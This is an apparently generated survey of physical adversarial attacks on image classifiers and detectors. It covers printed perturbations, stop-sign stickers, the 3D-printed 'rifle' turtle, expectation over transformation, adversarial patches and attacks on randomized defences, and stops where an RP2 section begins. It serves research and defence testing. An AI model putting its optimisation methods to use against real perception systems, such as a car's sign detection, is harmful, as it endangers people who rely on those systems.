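# Physical adversarial perturbations that survive changes of viewpoint, distance and lighting

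## Why perturbations that work on image files often fail on printed objects

A physical adversarial perturbation is a change to a real object, such as a printed texture or a sticker, that makes a computer-vision model misread camera images of the object. Research on these perturbations grew out of work on image files. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely visible change could make a neural network misclassify a photograph, and that the same change could mislead a second network trained on different pictures. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example.

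In those first experiments, researchers fed the altered file directly into the model. A perturbation on a stop sign has to be printed, lit by daylight and captured by a camera's lens and sensor before it reaches the model in a car, and early perturbations often lost much of their effect in the process.

### What the attacker computes

A classifier takes an image and returns a label. A detector takes a whole scene, draws a box around each thing it finds and labels the box. Engineers train both by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. For a classifier the usual loss is

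$$J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X),$$

where $X$ is the image, $y$ the correct label and $p$ the probability that the model gives to that label. A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6.

Training adjusts the model's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to push the loss up. The tool for this is the gradient $\nabla_X J$, which gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which a small change there raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

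$$X_{adv} = X + \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y)).$$

Each pixel value moves up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. This limit on how far any pixel value may move is called a norm bound. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 16 allows a shift of 16 steps. Researchers use the bound as a rough proxy for invisibility.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce the wrong answer the attacker chose. Attackers also differ in what they know. In the terminology of *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and training data, so can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker has no access at all and typically builds the perturbation on a substitute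 model, hoping that it also works on the target model.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes are enough because networks behave almost linearly, and a linear score adds up the effects of its inputs. Such a score has the form $w^\top x$, with one weight per pixel value, so a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by $w^\top \eta$. If every element of $\eta$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, the change is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 1/255 of the full brightness range in this way shifts the score by about 590 times the average weight size.

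Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel when multiplied by the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues still consider the cause of adversarial examples an open question, but the linear account offers a simple explanation for their fragility. In this account, a perturbation works because its sign at each pixel matches the sign of the gradient there. Shifting, blurring or rescaling the pattern disrupts that match and leaves something closer to random noise.

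### From file to object and back to file

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey of over 100 studies, split the route into manufacturing, which turns the file into a thing, and re-sampling, which turns the thing back into a file. In their notation the model receives

$$x_{adv} = x + R(M(\delta), c),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation as computed, $M$ is manufacturing, $R$ is re-sampling and $c$ stands for the conditions on the day. The attacker chooses $\delta$ and has only partial control over the rest.

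Printing first alters the perturbation itself. A printer has only a few inks and cannot match every colour in the file, and a low-resolution printer merges neighbouring pixels. Wang and colleagues note that a high-resolution printer and smooth art paper each preserve more of the pattern. The print's position and tilt relative to the camera then change how the pattern appears. Photographed from one side, it looks squeezed along one axis. Lighting also makes the printed colours brighter or darker. Shade reduces the contrast, a low sun adds a tint, and glare hides whole areas.

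The camera's lens blurs fine detail, and camera motion blurs it further. The sensor adds noise and samples the scene on its own grid, whose pixels do not line up with those of the original file. Many cameras then compress the picture as a JPEG, which discards some of the finest variation. Software then shrinks or crops the frame to the size the model expects. Suppose a perturbation is computed at 224 pixels across a sign, and the sign is 32 pixels across in the final frame. Each of those pixels averages 49 of the originals, so neighbouring increases and decreases in pixel value largely cancel.

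The result of all this is the digital-to-physical gap, the loss of attack success between the file and the photographed object.

### The printed photographs of 2016

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured how often perturbations that work on image files fail on flat prints. They attacked Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories), with white-box access. They printed unaltered and perturbed images in pairs on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed the sheets with a phone from roughly straight on, in normal indoor light. Software used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and cut out the images. Each test began with 102 images.

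They compared three ways of making the perturbation. The "fast" method is the single step described above. The basic iterative method takes many steps of size 1 and clips the result to the bound after each step. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but toward the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which makes it a targeted attack.

Their yardstick was the destruction rate. Take only the images that the model gets right when unaltered and wrong when perturbed. The destruction rate $d$ is the share of these that the model gets right again after printing and photographing:

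$$d = \frac{\text{images right unaltered, wrong as perturbed file, right as perturbed photo}}{\text{images right unaltered, wrong as perturbed file}}.$$

With $\epsilon = 16$ and randomly chosen images, the results for the model's first guess were these:

| Method | Accuracy, perturbed files | Accuracy, perturbed photos | Accuracy, unaltered photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
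| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Printing reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class attack reduced the model's accuracy on image files to nearly zero but lost most of its effect in print, while the crude one-step "fast" method kept almost all of its effect. The model misclassified about two-thirds of the photos of prints altered by the fast method, though it also misclassified a fifth of the photos of unaltered images. With a smaller perturbation, $\epsilon = 2$, the fast method's destruction rate rose to 61.1%.

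Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to repeated small steps finding subtler patterns, which are fitted so closely to exact pixel values that printing disrupts them. A second test supports this explanation. It used only images on which the attack had already succeeded as a file, with the model at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. For the fast method, these images survived better, as one would expect, and the destruction rate was 5.1%. For the basic iterative method, the rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0%, apparently because high confidence on the file was a sign of overfitting to it.

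To find out which distortions do the most harm, they also applied them one at a time to 1,000 image files. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods. In these tests, the loss of fine detail therefore did much more damage than a uniform change of light.

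The destruction rate records only whether the correct label came back, so a targeted attack can lose its chosen label and still count as having survived. The results are even more limited for a moving camera, because the software straightened and rescaled every photo before classification, which removed most of the effect of angle and distance. However, the three researchers had not tried to adapt their perturbations to the printer or the camera, and they presented their success rates as a lower bound. Researchers at Intel, the University of Colorado Boulder and HiddenLayer took up that task in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which returned to small perturbations on real objects.

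### Crops, stop signs and a moving car

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) had already given evidence that a change of framing alone could make a perturbation ineffective, though its experiments used only image files. Its method, inspired by the way the eye looks closely at one region at a time, crops part of the image, resizes it and classifies the crop. AlexNet, an early image classifier, had the right label among its first five guesses for 78.4% of ImageNet test images. Perturbing the images cut that to 0.5%, and cropping the perturbed images to the object brought it back to 78.0%.

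Their explanation was that training on objects of many sizes, in many positions, teaches a network to recognize an object when its size or position changes. This training doesn't teach the network to respond the same way to a perturbation after it is shifted or resized, because the perturbation doesn't look like an object.

The recovery looks more complete than it was because Luo and colleagues used the smallest perturbation that would cause an error in each image, so weakening it slightly was enough to correct the error. When they fixed the perturbation at a size people could barely see, cropping recovered 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. Perturbations computed against the cropped image itself reduced AlexNet's accuracy to 1.8%, but shifting the crop a little restored it to 76.8%. They saw this as an advantage for the defender, who can always pick another crop. But each perturbation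 accounted for at most one framing, so the experiment did not test what an attacker might do by preparing for many.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois extended the argument to road signs in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They photographed stop signs from a car and perturbed the images to defeat YOLO, a detector that predicts boxes and labels from a grid laid over the frame. They allowed very large changes, up to 51 steps out of 255 for the one-step method, so that a failure could not be blamed on perturbations being too small. Then they printed the perturbed signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances.

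At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those with the iterative perturbation, so the attack removed more than half of the detections. At 1.5 metres it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect, although YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance too, which leaves few cases to judge by. Perturbations made with the one-step method against a separate sign classifier had a coarser pattern and removed a larger share of YOLO's detections at the longer distance. They reduced the detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, though that test used only 30 signs. Lu and colleagues inferred that each perturbation works best at a particular distance and is less effective when the camera is nearer or further away.

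For the road test, the researchers fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, with a camera on the windscreen and YOLO processing two frames per second. The perturbed signs rarely caused an error. In one run, YOLO labelled a sign as a sports ball for two frames, but the researchers thought low resolution and YOLO's ordinary error rate were more likely to blame than the perturbation. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would detect the stop sign.

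The paper's title claimed more than this evidence supported. The text said only that people "might not need to worry" in many real circumstances. None of the three attacks was designed to handle changes of distance. The paper also conceded that much of its method's optimization went toward parts of YOLO's output unrelated to the stop sign. According to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Goodfellow said the results showed that the perturbations "do clearly interfere" with the detector. His frequent co-author Nicolas Papernot expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern for several angles. David Forsyth, who co-wrote the paper, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

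In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, which tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on signs that Evtimov and colleagues had made with posters and stickers to mislead a sign classifier. Both detectors found these signs about as well as real ones. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each photo to the sign and resized it before classifying it, and Lu and colleagues argued that a tight crop removes most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector has to draw its own box and seldom draws it exactly. The usual test counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. The pattern's position within the box therefore changes from one frame to the next, and the pattern would have to keep working despite these shifts too. Lu and colleagues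 claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that misled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

That changed within two months, when the same laboratory released *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). The paper reported a way to construct adversarial examples that misled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN and also worked as physical objects, though they needed large perturbations.

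The lasting part of the July paper was the question in its abstract of whether anyone could construct examples that are adversarial "for many or most viewing conditions". The fragility it described was real. Days after it appeared, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a post for the AI company OpenAI, showed a picture of a cat that was classified as a "desktop computer" because of a perturbation; enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 was enough to restore the label "tabby cat". *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) read the papers by Luo, Lu and their colleagues as implying that adversarial examples were no practical concern, since real cameras see things from many distances and angles. Athalye and Sutskever tried the obvious fix of computing one perturbation against five zoom levels at once, but it worked at those five and failed in between.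 A camera on a moving car passes through every distance in between, so a single fixed pattern would have to work over the whole range. They proposed optimising the perturbation's average effect over randomly sampled views, a method they named expectation over transformation (EOT). The next question was whether one perturbation made this way could work on a solid object seen from any side.

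## The 3D-printed turtle: optimising over a distribution of viewpoints and lighting

A solid object is a harder test than a flat print, because turning it hides part of its surface and brings another part into view. Athalye and Sutskever first released *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* in 2017. The 2018 version, by Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, extends EOT to solid objects. They made a turtle on a commercial colour 3D printer, and a standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different sides.

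### From one view to an average over views

The usual targeted attack on an image file solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here $x$ is the original image, a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $x'$ is the altered image, and $y_t$ is the wrong label the attacker has chosen. The attacker raises the log-probability the model assigns to $y_t$ while keeping the size of the change, $\|x' - x\|_p$, below $\epsilon$. When $p = \infty$, this size is the largest change to any pixel value, which gives the norm bound of the previous section.

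No camera appears in this problem. The model receives exactly $x'$, so the best solution may depend on details that the slightest turn of the object would destroy. EOT puts a function $t$ between the attacker and the model. The attacker controls $x'$, the model receives $t(x')$, and $t$ might rotate the picture by ten degrees, darken it or add noise. The attacker chooses a transformation distribution $T$, which sets the range of such functions and their probabilities, and maximises the average over it:

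$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right].$$

The logarithm falls steeply as the probability nears zero, which gives extra weight to views in which the attack fails.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues changed the size limit as well. For a solid object, $x$ is a texture, the flat colour image that wraps around a 3D shape, and $t(x)$ is a picture of the shape from one side. The distance between two textures is a poor guide to what an observer notices, since some parts of the texture fill much of the picture and others hardly appear. They therefore limited the expected perceived distance,

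$$\delta = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right],$$

where $d$ is a distance between two pictures. The same $t$ acts on the original and the altered texture, so a change of pose by itself adds nothing to the distance. The full problem is then

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d.$$

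Solving this directly would mean moving $x'$ back inside a complicated region after every step. They used a Lagrangian form instead, in which a penalty replaces the limit:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, \|\text{LAB}(t(x')) - \text{LAB}(t(x))\|_2\right].$$

LAB is a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. With ordinary red, green and blue values, the same numerical step can be obvious in one colour and barely visible in another. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the optimisation penalises visible changes.

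The same sampled pictures supply both terms, so the penalty needs no separate set of views. But no value of $\lambda$ guarantees a particular size of change, so the attacker has to search for a suitable one. For flat images, the researchers used one fixed value. For each simulated 3D object and target label, they tried four values and, according to the paper, kept the smallest that still gave a 90% success rate on 100 new transformations. They may have meant the largest, since a larger $\lambda$ makes the change less visible.

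A neural network has no simple formula for its average output over $T$, so the attacker estimates the gradient by sampling. Write $\ell(x', t)$ for the quantity inside the brackets. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, which gives

$$\nabla_{x'} \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[\ell(x', t)] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[\nabla_{x'} \ell(x', t)] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} \ell(x', t_i).$$

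At each step the attacker draws $n$ random transformations, applies each to the current $x'$, and computes its gradient by backpropagating through the classifier and then the transformation. The attacker averages these gradients, moves $x'$ a little in that direction and clips it to valid pixel values. Each step uses new draws, whereas the earlier test used the same five zoom levels throughout. Because the views keep changing, a pattern has to work over most of the range to do well.

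### Two pixels and two views

A made-up example with two pixels shows the effect of averaging and its drawback. Suppose that changing the pixels by $(a, b)$ moves the target label's score by $3a - b$. Half the time, the camera swaps the two pixels, and the score moves by $3b - a$ instead. Neither pixel may change by more than 0.1.

An attacker who considers only the normal view picks $(0.1, -0.1)$, which raises the score by 0.4. In the swapped view the same change lowers the score by 0.4, so on average the attack achieves nothing. EOT maximises the average,

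$$\tfrac{1}{2}(3a - b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3b - a) = a + b,$$

and the best change is now $(0.1, 0.1)$.

| Change | Normal view | Swapped view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for one view, (0.1, −0.1) | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Best on average, (0.1, 0.1) | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The attack now works in both views, but only half as strongly as the single-view attack does in its one good view. To make up for this, the attacker has to make a larger change. Suppose the model switches to the target label only when the score rises by at least 0.3. For one view, a change of 0.075 per pixel is enough, since $4 \times 0.075 = 0.3$. For both views, the attacker needs $3a - b \geq 0.3$ and $3b - a \geq 0.3$. Adding the two conditions gives $a + b \geq 0.3$, so at least one pixel has to change by at least 0.15, twice as much as before. If the limit is 0.1 per pixel, no change can switch the label in both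 views.

The outcome also depends on the probabilities in $T$. If the camera swaps the pixels only one time in ten, the average becomes $2.6a - 0.6b$, and the best change is again $(0.1, -0.1)$, which fails in every swapped view. An attack can therefore have a good average and still fail completely in a rare view. The logarithm in the real objective makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and some later researchers optimised for the worst view instead.

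### Why rendering a texture is a linear map

To apply EOT to a turtle, the attacker needs to know how each pixel of a picture of the turtle changes when the texture changes. Rendering looks too complicated for that. The software places the shape in space, works out which surfaces face the camera, applies perspective and adds light. But in a simple renderer all of this depends on the shape, the pose and the light, and none of it on the colours in the texture. Once the pose is fixed, so is the part of the texture that lies behind each pixel of the picture. The colour of that pixel is a weighted sum of a few texture pixels, plus a constant. The whole picture is therefore

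$$t(x) = Mx + b.$$

The matrix $M$ has one row for each pixel of the picture and one column for each pixel of the texture, and most of its entries are zero. A picture pixel that falls halfway between two texture pixels has an entry of 0.5 in each of their columns. A picture pixel that shows the background has a row of zeros, so its colour comes from $b$.

If $g$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to the picture, then the gradient with respect to the texture is $M^\top g$. The gradient for each texture pixel is a weighted sum of the gradients of the picture pixels in which it appears. A texture pixel on the far side of the turtle does not appear in the picture, so its gradient is zero. A single pose can therefore guide changes to only part of the surface.

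Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues modified an existing renderer to also output the texture coordinates behind each pixel, from which they computed $M$ and $b$. Both change with every pose, so each new pose takes a lot of computation. Each step averaged over a batch of 40 poses, of which at least 8 had to be new and the rest could come from the previous batch. With only 8 new poses per step, a pose stays in use for about five steps on average, so consecutive gradient estimates share most of their errors and provide less information than estimates from two entirely new batches would.

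The linear map leaves out some effects of light, such as the tint one coloured part of an object casts on another. Later researchers used more detailed renderers.

### The range of conditions

The researchers used separate distributions of transformations for flat images, simulated objects and objects they intended to print. They drew each quantity independently and uniformly from the ranges below. Colour and brightness are on a scale from 0 to 1, and camera distances are in the renderer's own units.

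| Transformation | Flat images | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | distance 2.5 to 3.0 | distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | any | any |
| Shift | anywhere in the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Plain background, each colour channel | none | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness, amount added | −0.05 to 0.05 | none | −0.15 to 0.15 |
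| Brightness, multiplied by | none | none | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, amount added | none | none | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied by | none | none | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | none | 0 to 0.1 |

The extra rows for printed objects represent the effects of lighting, the camera sensor and the printer. Colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so the researchers could not correct for the error in advance. Instead, they included a range of colour errors in $T$ and looked for a texture that would work despite them.

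The turtle could face any direction, but the other ranges were much narrower. The greatest distance was only 20% more than the smallest, whereas a car's distance from a sign shrinks many-fold as it approaches. The lighting model was also crude. It brightened, darkened or tinted the whole picture and had no moving shadows or glare. Uniform changes of brightness had done the least damage to adversarial perturbations in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues.

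### What the tests found

All the tests used Inception v3, the classifier from the 2016 experiments, with white-box access and target labels picked at random. The researchers measured the share of views in which the classifier gave the chosen target label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[C(t(x'), y_t)\right], \qquad C = 1 \text{ if the label is } y_t \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is the success rate for a targeted attack. The flat-image test used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, each with its own target. The simulated test used ten shapes (a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi) with 20 targets each. The physical test used two printed objects, the turtle with "rifle" as its target and a baseball with "espresso".

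| Test | Altered examples | Views of each | Target label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, in software | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 3D objects, in software | 200 | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 1 | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 1 | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The random views alone caused some errors. The classifier correctly labelled 70.0% of the views of the unaltered flat images and 68.8% of the views of the unaltered simulated objects. These errors do not inflate the targeted success rates, because the unaltered versions got the target label in 0.01% of views. The classifier correctly labelled every photograph of the unaltered prints.

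The attack was less reliable and more visible on solid objects than on flat images. The standard deviation of the success rate across examples was 4.4 percentage points for flat images and 21.7 for simulated objects, where a long tail of examples did badly. The average change per pixel, measured in LAB space, was about a hundred times larger for the simulated objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues note that a wider distribution of transformations usually needs a larger perturbation. For example, making an example robust to rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller perturbation than making it robust to rotation, shifting and rescaling together.

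When the classifier did not give a printed object the target label, it was usually still wrong. In total, it misclassified the turtle in 98% of photographs and the baseball in 90%. The other wrong labels tended to be close in meaning to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery".

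The digital-to-physical gap for the two printed objects is unknown, because the paper gives no simulated success rate for their textures. The 83.4% from simulation is an average over 200 textures under a distribution without noise or colour errors, so its closeness to the turtle's 82% does not show that printing had little effect. The other printed object reached only 59%, and two objects are too few to show what a typical printed object would do.

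The camera positions add a further uncertainty. The researchers walked around each object and moved it up and down while photographing it, and they explain in a footnote that they don't call the viewpoints random because no program drew them from a distribution. The 82% therefore comes from views that people chose, and they may have favoured some angles without meaning to. Even 100 truly random views would leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for the turtle and 10 for the baseball. The caption to the paper's first picture says the turtle is classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", which is a stronger claim than the count supports.

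The researchers allowed visible changes as long as a person could still identify the original object. They describe many of their altered examples as imperceptibly different from the originals and others as noticeably changed, but they report no test with observers. They expected that a more accurate printer, or a better model of its colours, would have allowed smaller changes.

### Where the method fails

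Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues describe two situations in which EOT cannot produce a working example. In the first, the limit on visible change is too tight, as in the two-pixel case, where the attacker needed 0.15 but was allowed only 0.1. In the second, the distribution of transformations is too broad. Their extreme example is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which removes both the attacker's pattern and the object from the image.

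Less extreme distributions can also defeat the attack. If the camera in the two-pixel case reversed the sign of every change half the time, instead of swapping the pixels, the attacker would lose in one view whatever they gained in the other. The average gain would be zero for every possible change, however large.

EOT doesn't guarantee that an attack will work outside the chosen distribution. The printed turtle kept its "rifle" label in three photographs under very different lighting, which suggests that a crude model of the conditions can be enough. But the photographs don't establish how far away the camera can be, or how strong the glare, before the attack stops working. An attacker who needs more certainty has to model the conditions more exactly, and a defender can test a system under conditions that an attacker probably left out.

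### A patch for any scene

The turtle's texture worked on one object. In December 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues used EOT in *Adversarial Patch* to design a sticker meant to work in any scene. They dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see and looked for a small printed pattern that would determine a classifier's output regardless of what else was in the picture.

They defined an operator $A(p, x, l, t)$ that takes a patch $p$, transforms it by $t$ (a rotation or a change of size, for instance) and pastes it into an image $x$ at location $l$. They then solved

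$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x, t, l}\left[\log P(y_t \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right].$$

Here $y_t$ is again the target label, and the average runs over random transformations, random locations and now also a set of training images. Because the background changes between samples, the patch can't depend on any particular one. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of attack universal because a single change misleads the model on all or most inputs.

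In Brown and colleagues' best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. They attribute this to how classifiers are trained. A photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out whatever stands out most, and the sticker stands out more than any real object. If this explanation is right, a detector, which labels each object separately, should find a toaster where the sticker is and label the rest of the scene as before.

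They measured success on image files, pasting the patch at random places in 400 test images for each patch size. One patch, trained on five classifiers together, worked on all five. To imitate a black-box attack, they trained a patch on four of the classifiers and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which did much worse than the patches. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of its effect.

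There is less evidence for the printed sticker. Brown and colleagues showed it working in photographs and a video but gave no success rate, and they advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright. It had some effect on a commercial image-recognition app that they had not trained it against, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggested that adjusting the colours for the printer might have helped.

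They also argued that an attacker may not need to hide anything, because many systems run without a person checking each image, and someone who noticed the sticker might take it for art. In this report's terms, such a patch is perceptible but can still be inconspicuous. Giving up imperceptibility let them optimise over a much wider distribution, since they could alter the small area the patch covered without limit.

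### Random transformations as a defence

Luo and colleagues had seen an advantage in being able to pick another crop of an image, and by 2018 researchers had built defences on this idea. These defences altered each image at random before the model classified it, so that an attacker could not predict the model's input. But an attacker who knows the distribution of these alterations can apply EOT over it.

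Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) did this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. One of the defences they attacked, by Xie and colleagues, resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues had tested their defence against attacks that used a small fixed set of these combinations, and Inception v3 still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. They called an attack using a much larger set "computationally impossible".

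Each step of EOT needs only a sample of the combinations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it to reduce the accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, and the classifier gave every image the chosen target label. They counted an attack as a success only if it worked ten times out of ten. No pixel changed by more than about 8 steps out of 255. They thought the original test had failed because its perturbations were overfitted to the few fixed combinations, as had happened with the five zoom levels.

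They defeated random cropping and rescaling in the same way. Some other defences used operations with no usable gradient, such as rebuilding an image from small pieces of unaltered photographs. For these, they combined EOT with a technique that runs the real operation to get the model's output but uses a simple approximation to compute the gradient. Seven of the nine defences they studied relied on making gradients hard to compute, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

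#### How many samples

EOT does not specify how many transformations to draw at each step. The random error in the average gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples and four times the computation.

Early work suggested that a small number of samples is enough. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that 10 gave useful gradients against a defence that switches off parts of the network at random. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain beyond 10. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes averaging over 40 random masks to attack a defence that hides random pixels and fills them in again. But the number needed depends on the defence and on the size of the perturbation. In *DRIFT* (2025), going from 10 samples to 20 lowered the defended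 model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point when pixels could change by 1/255, and about 6 points when they could change by 8/255.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether these attacks needed several samples per step by repeating five published attacks with one sample per step, usually with smaller steps or more of them. Against the random resizing of Xie and colleagues, the published attack used 30 samples at each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradient computations. An attack with one sample at each of 200 steps matched its 100% success rate. Across all five defences, the single-sample attacks succeeded at least 96.1% of the time, counting any error as success. They worked because an attack with many small steps already averages over the random draws, one draw per step. Several samples per step helped only when the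 defence was highly random.

Gao and colleagues found that adding more randomness to the defence also has a drawback. A model makes more mistakes on heavily altered images, so its developers have to train it on altered images until it copes with them. For a simplified model, the researchers proved that the protection shrinks as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the alterations. Random alterations that never changed the classifier's answer would provide no protection.

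#### Gradients that disagree

Highly random defences expose a weakness of plain EOT. Each random draw gives a different gradient, and when the differences are large, an average over a few draws is mostly noise. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, relate this to a known result about optimisation with noisy gradients. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after $K$ steps is of the order of

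$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimates. The first term falls quickly and the second slowly, so noisy gradients call for a very large number of steps. Neural networks are not convex, so the formula is only a guide here.

They built a defence from a pool of 33 kinds of random transformation and tuned it to resist attack. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it classified 89% of unaltered images correctly. A standard EOT attack reduced its accuracy to about 71%, while their own attack reduced it to 6%.

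Part of the improvement came from changing the order of the averaging. Plain EOT computes a loss for each random draw and then averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the model's raw scores over the draws first and computed one loss from the result, which made the gradient estimates less noisy. They also gave more weight to the gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. The third change was to add momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, so the attack uses past samples as well as new ones. Without momentum, the other two changes lowered accuracy only to 51%. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, the attack did only slightly better than plain EOT, lowering accuracy to 30% instead of 34%.

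EOT is still a standard tool for testing randomised defences in 2026, including those based on purification. In purification, a generative model cleans each image before classification, often by adding noise and removing it in many small steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) likens EOT in this setting to an attack transferred from one model to another. The attacker optimises for the average of many random runs, but the defence then makes a single new run. Similarly, each photograph of a printed object is one new draw of angle, light and noise.

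Each sample requires a full run of the purifier, so the computation needed soon limits the test. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a test with 8 samples at each of only 20 steps. If such a small attack fails, the defence may be strong, or the attack may have been too weak to test it.

More samples do not make up for a poor gradient. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked one purification defence twice, using 20 samples per step each time. The defended model's accuracy was 49.8% when the attack used an approximate gradient and 6.1% when it used the exact gradient.

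Du and colleagues also found that the final measurement needs to be repeated. They ran three trials against another purifier on the same 60 images. With one run of the purifier per image, the accuracies were 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. When they ran it 50 times per image, all three were between 55.0% and 58.3%.

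## Stickers on a stop sign: training on real photographs and synthetic changes

The 3D printer produced the turtle and its pattern together, but a stop sign is already standing at a junction, so an attacker can only add something to its surface. An approaching car's camera then sees the altered sign from many distances. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed posters and stickers for this situation in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), optimises one pattern for its average effect over many views, as EOT does. EOT generates all its views in software, while RP2 also uses photographs of a real sign.

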